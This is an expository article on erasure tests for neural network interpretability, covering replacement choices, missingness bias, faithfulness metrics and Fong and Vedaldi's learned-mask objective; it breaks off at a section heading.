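# Meaningful perturbation and representation erasure: testing which inputs a neural network relies on

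## What an erasure test asks of a network

An erasure test checks which parts of an input a trained neural network relies on. The tester removes or overwrites part of an input that the network has already processed, such as a photograph or a film review, then runs the network again and compares the two outputs. If the output changes, the missing part mattered to it, at least when the rest of the input was present. The same procedure works on the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

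High accuracy does not show which inputs a network relies on. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A network could then label every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. Erasing the bear and the snow separately from a picture should show which of them the label depends on.

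In the best-known early version of the test, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at every position, the probability that an image classifier assigned to the correct class. Plotting those probabilities by position gives a heat map, which is one kind of attribution map (a score for each part of an input, measuring how much it mattered to the output). In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the top class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Both examples are hand-picked, but the car illustrates that strong activity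 inside a network does not guarantee that the output depends on it.

Two later papers generalised the idea. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, dimensions of word vectors and hidden units in text models. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) replaced the fixed square with a mask learned separately for each image.

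### Scores, masks and replacements

A classifier takes an input x and returns one number for each class. The class score, f(x), is the number for the class under study. It is either a probability or the raw number that the network's last step turns into a probability. The prediction is the class with the highest score, and a flip is a change in the prediction.

A mask m assigns each part of the input a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the part and 0 erases it. Something has to stand where the erased part was, and that is the replacement, r. For an image, the masked value at pixel u is

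m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · r(u)

so a mask value of 0.5 mixes the pixel and its replacement half and half. Fong and Vedaldi use this formula with an average colour or random noise as the replacement. When they blur instead, the mask controls how strong the blur is at each pixel. With words, a mask usually takes only the values 0 and 1.

A toy network takes an input with three parts, A, B and C. It outputs 1 when C is present together with A or B (or both), and 0 otherwise. When all three parts are present, the output is 1. Erasing A alone or B alone doesn't change the output, because C and the other part are still there. Erasing C alone changes the output to 0.

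### Four choices

Anyone running an erasure test has to decide what to erase, what to replace it with, how to search among the possible erasures, and which change in the output to measure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarize the results as an explanation. Their scheme assumes the features are already defined. This is rarely true for images and text, so the unit of erasure is treated as a separate choice here.

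The result of an erasure test can depend on how the input is divided into units. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) shows sliding-square maps of one image, made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels a side, and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth. That choice is based on how the map looks rather than on which map is right. In the toy network, an analyst who erases A and B together will see the output flip but will not learn that either one alone would have been enough.

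The replacement is meant to represent an absent input, which has a plain meaning in the toy network but not in a photograph. The network still processes a grey patch as input, and the patch may make the picture out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method makes assumptions. They want researchers to report assumptions such as what represents an absent feature.

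The main constraint on the search is how many times the network must be run. Erasing parts one at a time takes one run per part. Trying every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 8 for the toy network and over a million for a twenty-word sentence. Practical methods use a number of runs between these two, so they may miss the best answer.

An erasure test also has to specify which change in the output counts. It can be a change in the predicted class or a fall in a class score, either for the class the network predicted or for the correct one. Li and colleagues tracked the correct label, so erasing a word sometimes improved the score, and they used those words to study the model's mistakes. It also matters whether the score is a probability. Probabilities over all classes add up to one, so the probability of "pomeranian" can fall merely because the score for "tennis ball" rose. Simonyan,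 Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores for a closely related reason. When they generated images to maximise a class, the class's probability could rise just because the scores of other classes fell.

Covert and colleagues point out that the choices in their scheme are independent, and they built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Two tests can therefore disagree about the same network without either containing an error. According to Covert and colleagues, the methods all use John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Mill's method works poorly when either of two circumstances would have been enough to produce the outcome, as with A and B.

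### Deletion and preservation

A deletion test is a search for a small part whose erasure destroys the prediction. A preservation test is a search for a small part that is enough to keep the prediction when the rest is erased. Fong and Vedaldi write each as a quantity to make as small as possible:

- deletion: λ · (amount erased) + f(masked input)
- preservation: λ · (amount kept) − f(masked input)

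The number λ sets the penalty for each part deleted in the deletion test, or kept in the preservation test. In the toy network, with each part either kept or erased, the deletion quantity is 1 if nothing is deleted, λ if C is deleted, and 2λ if A and B are both deleted. Deleting C alone is therefore best for any λ below 1. For preservation, the quantity is 2λ − 1 for keeping A and C or B and C, 3λ − 1 for keeping all three, and 0 for keeping nothing. The two pairs tie for best when λ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, keeping nothing gives the lowest value but explains nothing about the network, so λ needs to be chosen with some care.

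If erasing two parts, A and B, together flips the network's output but erasing either alone does nothing, the two are redundant. A test that erases one part at a time cannot detect this redundancy because it gives both A and B a score of zero, as if the network did not use them.

The set {A, B} also shows that "minimal" has two meanings. No member of the set can be dropped, because putting back either A or B restores the output, but it is not the smallest flipping set, since {C} has only one member. Li and colleagues define their target as the smallest set, meaning the fewest words whose removal changes the label. Finding it for certain requires going through the combinations. A faster search starts with everything erased and puts parts back one by one, as long as the output stays flipped. Its result depends on the order in which it tries the parts. It ends at {A, B} if it tries C first and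 at {C} if it tries A and then B, and neither set can lose a member without restoring the output.

(In a real network that check is weaker than it looks. Erasing more can sometimes bring a prediction back, so a set may survive every attempt to drop one member and still contain a much smaller set that flips the output.)

On the preservation side, {A, C} and {B, C} are both minimal in both senses, and neither is a better explanation than the other. A program that reports only {A, C} gives a correct answer, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that A mattered and B did not, since the toy network treats A and B identically.

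Every flipping set must share a member with every preserving set, because a deletion that left A and C untouched, for example, would leave the output at 1. Since C belongs to both preserving pairs, deleting C alone flips the output. This reasoning holds whenever restoring a part never lowers the score, which is true of the toy network but not always true of trained networks.

Photographs with several copies of an object are much like the case of A and B. Dabkowski and Gal show a picture of seals in which a small region, with one seal and part of its face and whiskers, is enough to keep the classifier over 90% confident in "seal". The region that must be removed to destroy the prediction is much larger, because it has to include the evidence for all the seals. They found both regions with Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation procedure, which finds small regions but doesn't guarantee the smallest.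 *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with several dogs: a region covering any one of them may be enough to keep the class, but it is not the region to alter to change the prediction.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion and preservation become numbers once somebody has chosen a part to evaluate. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models that point to the passages behind their answers, proposed two measures. For a selected part S and the score of the predicted class,

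comprehensiveness(S) = f(x) − f(x with S erased)

sufficiency(S) = f(x) − f(x with only S kept)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the selected part lowered the score. Sufficiency should be low, since it measures how much the score falls when only the selected part is kept. DeYoung and colleagues offer both as measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what drives the output, but they call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

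For the toy network the values are:

| Selected part | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | 0 | 1 |
| {C} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, C} or {B, C} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 0 |

C alone has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, so the two measures are not interchangeable. They are closely related, though, because erasing S is the same as keeping everything else. The comprehensiveness of a part therefore equals the sufficiency of its complement, provided the replacement is the same. The table also shows two things the measures leave out. Selecting the entire input scores perfectly, so a comparison has to hold size fixed or penalize larger selections. {A, C} also scores perfectly on both measures, even though it omits B.

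The values are rarely so clean on real text. For one model of film-review sentiment, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. They averaged each measure over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. Comprehensiveness was 0.187 and sufficiency 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. The 0.187 has to be read against the random figure because erasing arbitrary words also lowers the score.

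Either measure can be negative. LIME's average sufficiency on a reading-comprehension dataset was −0.079, so on average the model was slightly more confident with only the selected words than with the full text. The scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a manipulation that raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 on a medical dataset while the model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

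### Why erase, when the gradient is cheaper?

The gradient of the class score gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues turned its magnitude into an attribution map, which requires only one backward pass through the network, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method. An erasure test can need hundreds of runs, so it is worth using only if it reveals something that the gradient does not.

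Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. They reasoned that a large weight marks an important pixel, and that a deep network is roughly linear close to any given image. Li and colleagues objected that derivative-based scores for text assume too much linearity. Fong and Vedaldi's objection is stronger because it applies even when the model is linear. The gradient of w·x + b is w for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a blank wall get the same map. The map therefore cannot show what in a particular image produced its score.

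Erasure does depend on the image. If the replacement is zero, erasing pixel i from the linear model lowers the score by exactly wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the pixel's original value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is the right comparison for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor had put 20,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 21,000 of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Erasing each investment in turn gives these amounts, which show where the money came from.

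The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, but it misleads people who read it as showing what the network used. Fong and Vedaldi concede that this problem is smaller for non-linear networks but argue that it does not vanish. They suggest that it may explain why gradient maps highlight regions with no obvious bearing on the class, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

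Gradients can also miss redundant inputs. Let a, b and c be mask values for the three parts of the toy network, and let the output be c · (a + b − ab), which matches the original rule when every value is 0 or 1. With everything present, the derivative is 1 for c and 0 for both a and b. Erasing A or B alone doesn't change the output either, but erasing both lowers it from 1 to 0. Fong and Vedaldi give such joint effects of several regions as a reason to learn a mask instead of sliding a square across the image.

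The result of erasure depends on the replacement value, as the linear model also shows. If xᵢ is replaced with rᵢ rather than zero, the score falls by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). A pixel that already has the replacement value therefore shows no effect, however large its weight. For example, painting over a black cat in black leaves the score unchanged, even if the network relies on the cat's pixels.

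## Choosing what replaces the erased part

Painting over a black cat in black leaves it unchanged, so the test cannot show whether the network relies on the cat. Grey paint would work for a black cat but not for a grey one, and no single colour works for every picture. In text, a tester can delete a word, but the remaining words form a different sentence. Each method therefore depends on an assumption about how the network will treat the altered input.

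### Grey, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi wanted an erasure to resemble something that could happen when a camera takes a picture, such as part of the scene being out of focus. They could not re-run the process that had produced each image, so they approximated such changes with grey, noise and blur.

A constant colour is a good replacement if it does not lead the network to favour any class. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked this by giving four networks images containing only the replacement. They measured the entropy of the output, which is highest when every class gets the same probability. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the maximum is 6.91.

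| Whole image consists of | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 6.90 | 6.31 | 5.09 | 4.08 |
| Mild noise | 5.11 | 5.59 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
| Strong noise | 2.61 | 4.38 | 4.07 | 4.67 |
| A heavily blurred photograph | 4.56 | 4.83 | 3.22 | 4.09 |
| An unaltered photograph | 1.73 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.09 |

AlexNet's output for a grey image has an entropy of 6.90, which corresponds to an even spread over about 990 classes, so grey is almost perfectly neutral for AlexNet. GoogleNet's output for grey corresponds to an even spread over about 59 classes, and noise is more neutral than grey for that network. The right choice therefore depends on the network, but checking a grey image takes only one run.

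This check can miss a problem, because an erasure test usually replaces only part of an image. A colour that is neutral when it fills the frame can still affect the prediction once it has edges. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out a random half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. The predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, then became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in dark squares slightly resembles. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and they found much the same with the dataset's average colour and with random colours.

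Blur avoids hard edges, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it produced fewer artefacts than noise or a constant colour. But blur removes only fine detail, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in an ImageNet picture after blurring all of it. In their tests, blur reduced missingness bias in ResNets without eliminating it, and some of the reduction may come from the content that blur leaves behind.

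Blurring a school bus leaves most of its yellow in place, and a classifier can rely on that colour. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of ImageNet photographs, a classifier still recognised only 8% of the school buses it had recognised before, compared with 83% of the minivans. A small fall in the score after blurring would therefore show only that the classifier relies little on the bus's fine detail. It could still rely on the rest of the bus, including its colour.

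### Generated infill

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, changed the question. Instead of asking how the classifier responds to a grey hole, they asked what it would output on average if the region contained something else that fits the rest of the picture. If S is the erased region and R is the rest, the quantity is

f(R) = average of f(R, s), with s drawn from p(s | R)

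where p(s | R) is the probability of each possible content s given the surroundings. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, so Chang and colleagues used a generative model, a network trained to fill holes in pictures, to approximate it.

"Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation" compared three simple replacements (average colour, blur and noise) with three that depend on the surroundings (the average of nearby pixels and two trained image-completion networks). On 1,000 images with randomly chosen pixels erased, a ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability when either trained network filled the gaps than with the other replacements. In preservation tests, CA-GAN, the more powerful of the two networks, also placed the smallest share of the attribution map outside the human-drawn box around the object.

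The ranking reversed on another measure, for which Chang and colleagues drew a box around each map's selected region and counted how often it failed to match the human-drawn box. The error was 57.0% with CA-GAN, 53.1% with the average colour and 46.7% with the average of nearby pixels. They argue that a compact map need not fill a box drawn around a whole animal. That is fair, since a classifier may need only the head, but it also means that neither box measure can show which replacement is best.

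Infill depends on a good generative model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to ease as generative models improve. But even a perfect model would often replace the erased content with more of the same, because that is what plausibly belongs there. Suppose that a classifier recognises Dabkowski and Gal's polar bears by the snow alone, scoring 1 when snow is present and 0 otherwise, and that a tester erases the snow around a bear. If the generative model puts snow back 95 times in 100, the average score falls by 0.05, whereas a replacement without snow would lower it by 1.

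Both figures are correct. The fall of 0.05 measures what the snow added to what the rest of the picture already implied, while the fall of 1 measures how the classifier behaves without snow. Someone looking for a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task) needs the fall of 1. Shortcuts exist because two things occur together in the data, and that is also when infill tends to restore what the tester erased.

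Infill also restricts the search, because a generative model requires each pixel to be marked as either present or missing, while a blending formula can use intermediate mask values such as 0.5. When Chang and colleagues added CA-GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's method, they had to round the mask to 0 or 1 first, and the maps changed a great deal with the rounding threshold. Their own method keeps a separate probability of erasure for every pixel and samples masks of 0s and 1s from those probabilities. This method took about a minute per image on one GPU.

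Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that methods using an outside generative model neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. They instead reflect an image's internal features across the boundary between two classes, then translate the result back into a picture. This produces a counterfactual, a similar image that the classifier labels differently. It shows what would have to change for the label to change, which is related to erasure but does not isolate the effect of removing one region.

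Counterfactual images have a clearer advantage when a class is defined by the absence of something. For example, a scan classified as showing no tumour has no tumour region to erase. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that masking is less informative for such scans and constructs counterfactual images instead.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

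With a vision transformer, a tester can erase part of an image without replacing it. The network cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers use attention, an operation through which each token draws information from the others, and they accept any number of tokens. The tester can therefore delete some tokens before the first attention layer and run the network on the rest. A convolutional network, by contrast, slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to fill the erased area with other pixel values.

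Jain and colleagues compared how ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, respond to missing patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped them from the input for ViT-S, removing them in random order, most salient first or least salient first. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches went first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" under different erasures, while the worst prediction from ViT-S was "sea slug".

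A second experiment is closer to how people use erasure in practice. Jain and colleagues erased the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether networks trained to list the objects in a scene still listed the same other objects. The vision transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's.

Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, since blacking out patches already caused much less bias in ViT-S than in ResNet-50. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further. However, dropping patches may still reveal an object's shape, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. Removing every patch of a bird leaves a bird-shaped gap that a network could in principle use.

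Missingness bias can determine what an explanation shows. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the patches it ranked as most important. For the same prediction, explanations that used different colours agreed with each other little more than random ones did. Jain and colleagues also learned masks with Fong and Vedaldi's method, using black as the replacement. Erasing the regions these masks picked out flipped ResNet-50's predictions no faster than erasing random regions. This is stronger evidence against black as a replacement than against learned masks, because the comparison also blacked out patches, and the resulting bias could have hidden a real difference.

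### Five ways to erase a word

A tester has more options with text models. The table shows what happens to "The film was not good" when a tester erases "not". A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding.

| Replacement | What the network receives | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the word out | "The film was good" | The shorter sentence stands for the original with a word missing |
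| MASK token | "The film was MASK good" | The network treats MASK as an unknown word |
| Zero embedding | The sentence with zeros in place of the fourth embedding | A list of zeros is neutral |
| Blocked attention | The sentence, with nothing drawn from "not" | Ignoring a position is equivalent to the word's absence |
| Averaging over substitutes | "The film was very good", "The film was really good" and so on | A language model's guesses are fair alternatives |

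Cutting "not" produces the most natural input here but also the most misleading one, because the sentence now means the opposite. It also moves the later words up by one position, which blocking attention to "not" avoids. Averaging over substitutes is the text equivalent of generated infill, and it also tends to restore what was erased. If the language model often produces "not" as a substitute, the measured effect of "not" shrinks.

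### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

Most of these replacements create out-of-distribution inputs, and researchers disagree about why that is a problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a fall in performance is ambiguous, because the network may have lost information it used or the altered input may be unlike anything in its training data.

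Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on altered images, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels were therefore enough to classify most of the images, so a shortage of information cannot by itself explain the fall to 0.5%. The original network may still have relied on something that the erasure destroyed, such as fine texture, while the new networks learned to use what was left.

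The same gap between information and reliance appears in an artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used. It has 16 features, all affected by a shared source of noise, but only four carry a signal about the label. They erased the other 12 first. A linear model that was not retrained quickly lost accuracy, whereas retrained models lost none until they began erasing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining makes a bad ranking of features look good.

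The way the data were built suggests another reading, which a two-feature version illustrates. Let x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η, where the label is the sign of z, and z and η are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label. But x₁ − x₂ equals z/10, so a model that subtracts x₂ is always right. Replacing x₂ with zero lowers its accuracy from 100% to about 53%, which correctly indicates that the model relied on x₂. In the 16-feature dataset, a model trained on all the features will generally use the extra ones to cancel noise in this way, but a retrained model can cancel it with the four informative features alone. Retraining therefore shows which features a model could do without, even when the original test correctly shows that this model used them.

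Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also reject the claim that the cause of the drop is ambiguous. They argue that, for a single trained network, the output dropped because the tester replaced some features. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different network, trained on different data.

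Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a network has learned to treat as evidence. But training does not determine how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data, so that response depends heavily on factors such as the random seed that set its initial weights and the designer's choices (the "model prior"). Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such responses socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

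Their example is BERT, a widely used language network, trained to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word with a MASK token always produces the same input, a lone MASK. The importance of any word is then f(word) − f(MASK), but the network can't learn f(MASK) from anything in the dictionary. Suppose two copies trained with different seeds both give "excellent" a positive score of 0.95, but one gives MASK 0.9 and the other 0.3. The word's importance is 0.05 in the first copy and 0.65 in the second, even if the copies agree on every word in the dictionary.

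The example is deliberately extreme. Most erasures leave some familiar text in place, and BERT's pretraining includes MASK tokens. Hase and colleagues base their general claim on the known sensitivity of networks to random seeds and training settings, and they leave the question of how strongly these factors affect explanations to future work.

Their reply to Hooker and colleagues also leaves part of the ambiguity unresolved. Replacing a feature removes the old content and adds something new, and either change can affect the output. When ResNet-50 labels a partly blackened image of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", the black squares themselves have probably contributed to that label. To investigate this without retraining the network, a tester can erase the same part several times with different replacements. If the score falls by a similar amount each time, the lost content is the more likely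 cause.

### How strongly networks react to each text replacement

Hase and colleagues measured how badly the five text replacements disturb a network. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two tasks, each copy with a different random seed. In SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it must decide whether a film review is positive or negative. They then erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. They chose the erased positions in the same way for every replacement, so they took a larger fall as a sign that the replacement was less familiar to the network.

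The two best options were blocking attention to the erased tokens and replacing them with MASK tokens. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than MASK tokens for BERT, and deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa.

Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best option, but the two were tested differently. For the other four replacements, Hase and colleagues erased ten random selections from each text and took the majority prediction, which is likely to be more accurate than a single prediction. They used only one selection for averaging because it was more than ten times slower. Accuracy may also be a poor measure of familiarity here, because a fluent substitute can change what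 a text means. If substitution turns a negative review into "The film was very good", a network that labels it positive is right about the new text but is counted as wrong.

### Training the network on erased inputs

Hase and colleagues make erased inputs familiar to the model by training on them, a method they call counterfactual training. Every batch contains each text twice with the same label, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on erased inputs by as much as 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the four replacements they tried. They left out averaging because it was too slow. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, with the largest loss, about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical evidence.

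Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues concede about their own method. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the resulting scores as more informative about a dataset's key features than about a particular model. Retraining also does not guarantee a neutral comparison, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in such scores.

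Counterfactual training avoids this objection only when a developer trains a network this way from the start and deploys that same network, so that the network being explained is the one in use. An auditor who receives a finished network would have to retrain a copy, and Hase and colleagues' argument would then apply to their own remedy, because the retrained copy is a different model.

A counterfactually trained network may also differ in which words it relies on, which is what the test is meant to measure. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a text, the best comprehensiveness found by random search was 55.78 points for ordinary networks and 31.62 for counterfactually trained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push an ordinary network's confidence to an extreme. But a network trained to answer from a twentieth of the words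 may also have learned to rely on more of them. If so, part of the gap reflects a real change in what the network uses, and the small loss of accuracy cannot rule this out.

Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that a retrained copy is more useful as a control. They retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches missing and compared each with its original. The two versions of ViT-S behaved much the same when patches were dropped, which is good evidence that the original already handled missing patches. The two versions of ResNet-50 behaved very differently, so tests that black out patches in the original ResNet-50 may be misleading.

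### Which replacement to use

Dropping patches is the best-supported choice for a vision transformer applied to photographs. It requires access to the network's internals and a mask that either keeps or drops each patch, so it doesn't suit methods that learn intermediate mask values.

With a convolutional network, it is safer to use two replacements that fail in different ways. The average of the surrounding pixels is quick to compute and did better than plain grey, blur or noise in several of Chang and colleagues' comparisons. Grey can be the second replacement if the network spreads its output almost evenly across the classes when given a fully grey image. Erasing random regions of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the replacement alone. Generated infill is worth the extra computation for measuring what a region adds to its surroundings, but it is a poor choice for finding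 shortcuts. Blur suits questions about fine detail.

Erasure suits medical scans with a positive finding, because there is a region to remove. A scan classified as clear has no such region, so testing it requires a counterfactual image.

For text models like BERT, blocked attention or a MASK token is the best starting point, and running both takes little extra effort. Zero embeddings offer few advantages. A tester who can only edit the text has to cut words out, and should check whether cutting them changed the sentence's meaning. Developers who know before training that they will need erasure tests can add counterfactual training. Blocked attention or MASK tokens are preferable for this because cutting words would sometimes give the network an ordinary sentence with the wrong label. For example, cutting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good" marked as negative.

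## Learning a mask over an image

After choosing a replacement, a tester must decide where to apply it. Sliding a square across a photograph tests only one shape and one size. Testing every region is impossible in practice, since even a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells allows 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. Fong and Vedaldi let each cell of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, so that the class score changes smoothly as the mask changes. A program can then improve the mask by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how the result responds to each cell and adjusting all the cells slightly.

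### The 2017 objective

A deletion test in its simplest form adds the class score to a penalty for the amount erased. Fong and Vedaldi found that minimising this sum alone tends to produce artefacts, meaning that the output changes because of the form of the mask or replacement and not because of the lost content. They therefore added a smoothness term and small random shifts of the photograph, called jitter. The full quantity to make as small as possible is

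λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts of f(masked image)

The first term adds up how much the mask erases. The second, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power β, so it is small when the mask changes gradually. The last term is the probability of the class, averaged over copies of the photograph shifted by up to three pixels.

The mask is a grid of 28 × 28 values. The program enlarges it to fit a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, then applies a blur of width 5, so each value controls a soft patch instead of a single pixel. At every step the program shifts the photograph, blurs it according to the mask, runs the network, and works backwards to find how each mask value affected the total. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, then updates the mask. The default is 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

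| Setting | Default | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size weight λ₁ | 10⁻⁴ | The mask erases more than it needs to | The mask erases too little, or nothing |
| Smoothness weight λ₂ | 10⁻² | Speckles and fine patterns appear | Small objects and thin parts drop out of the mask |
| Exponent β | 3 | Edges become sharper | Edges become softer |
| Shift | 0 to 3 pixels | The mask can depend on the exact position of pixels | The mask no longer lines up with narrow parts |
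| Blur width | 10 | The erased object stays recognisable | The erased patch approaches a flat colour |

The class score has no weight of its own, so lowering both λs has the same effect as giving the score more weight.

An invented example shows the trade-off between size and score. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog". Blurring the dog's face takes 40 cells and lowers the probability to 0.06. Blurring the whole dog takes 150 cells and lowers it to 0.01, and blurring everything lowers it to 0.001. Without the smoothness term, the totals for four values of λ₁ are:

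| Blurred region | λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ | λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ | λ₁ = 10⁻³ | λ₁ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Face | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 4.060 |
| Whole dog | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 15.010 |
| Whole photograph | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.785 | 78.401 |

The best choice is to blur the whole photograph in the first column, the dog in the second, the face in the third and nothing in the fourth, even though the network and the photograph are the same throughout. The best choice changes from the dog to the face at a λ₁ of about 0.00045, where the penalty for blurring the dog's other 110 cells equals the 0.05 drop in probability that blurring them causes.

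With the default weights, the penalty for hard edges is much larger than the penalty for size. A hard edge between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as the size penalty for erasing 100 cells. If the dog's face is a block of 5 by 8 cells, its outline has 26 such edges, so a sharp mask adds 0.26 for the outline and 0.004 for the area. Spreading an edge over four equal steps cuts its penalty to a sixteenth when β is 3, but only to a quarter when β is 2. This is why the default masks look like soft blobs, and why Fong and Vedaldi switched to β = 2 and λ₁ = 10⁻³ when they wanted sharper ones.

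The method also did poorly on very small objects, which they blamed on the size and smoothness terms. The smoothness term is the more likely cause, because its penalty for isolating one cell is 0.04, while the size penalty is 0.0001. But a tester can't simply drop the smoothness term. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which learns masks for a similar purpose, notes that total variation is not strictly required to find a minimal region, but that an area penalty alone often selects scattered speckles.

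Weak smoothing can also produce a mask that lowers the score without removing the object. When Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ and λ₂ to a tenth of their defaults, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the picture. In another example, they kept the default weights but replaced pixels with a constant colour. The resulting mask added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole, the target object, intact. The default weights therefore suit blur and may not suit another replacement.

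The blur formula printed in the 2017 paper is inconsistent with its formulas for replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise. In those formulas, a mask value of 1 keeps the pixel, but the blur formula sets the blur width at a pixel to 10 · m, so a value of 1 gives the strongest blur. The size term would then not penalise blurring the whole photograph. The width should be 10 · (1 − m), as in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019).

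### Where the search starts

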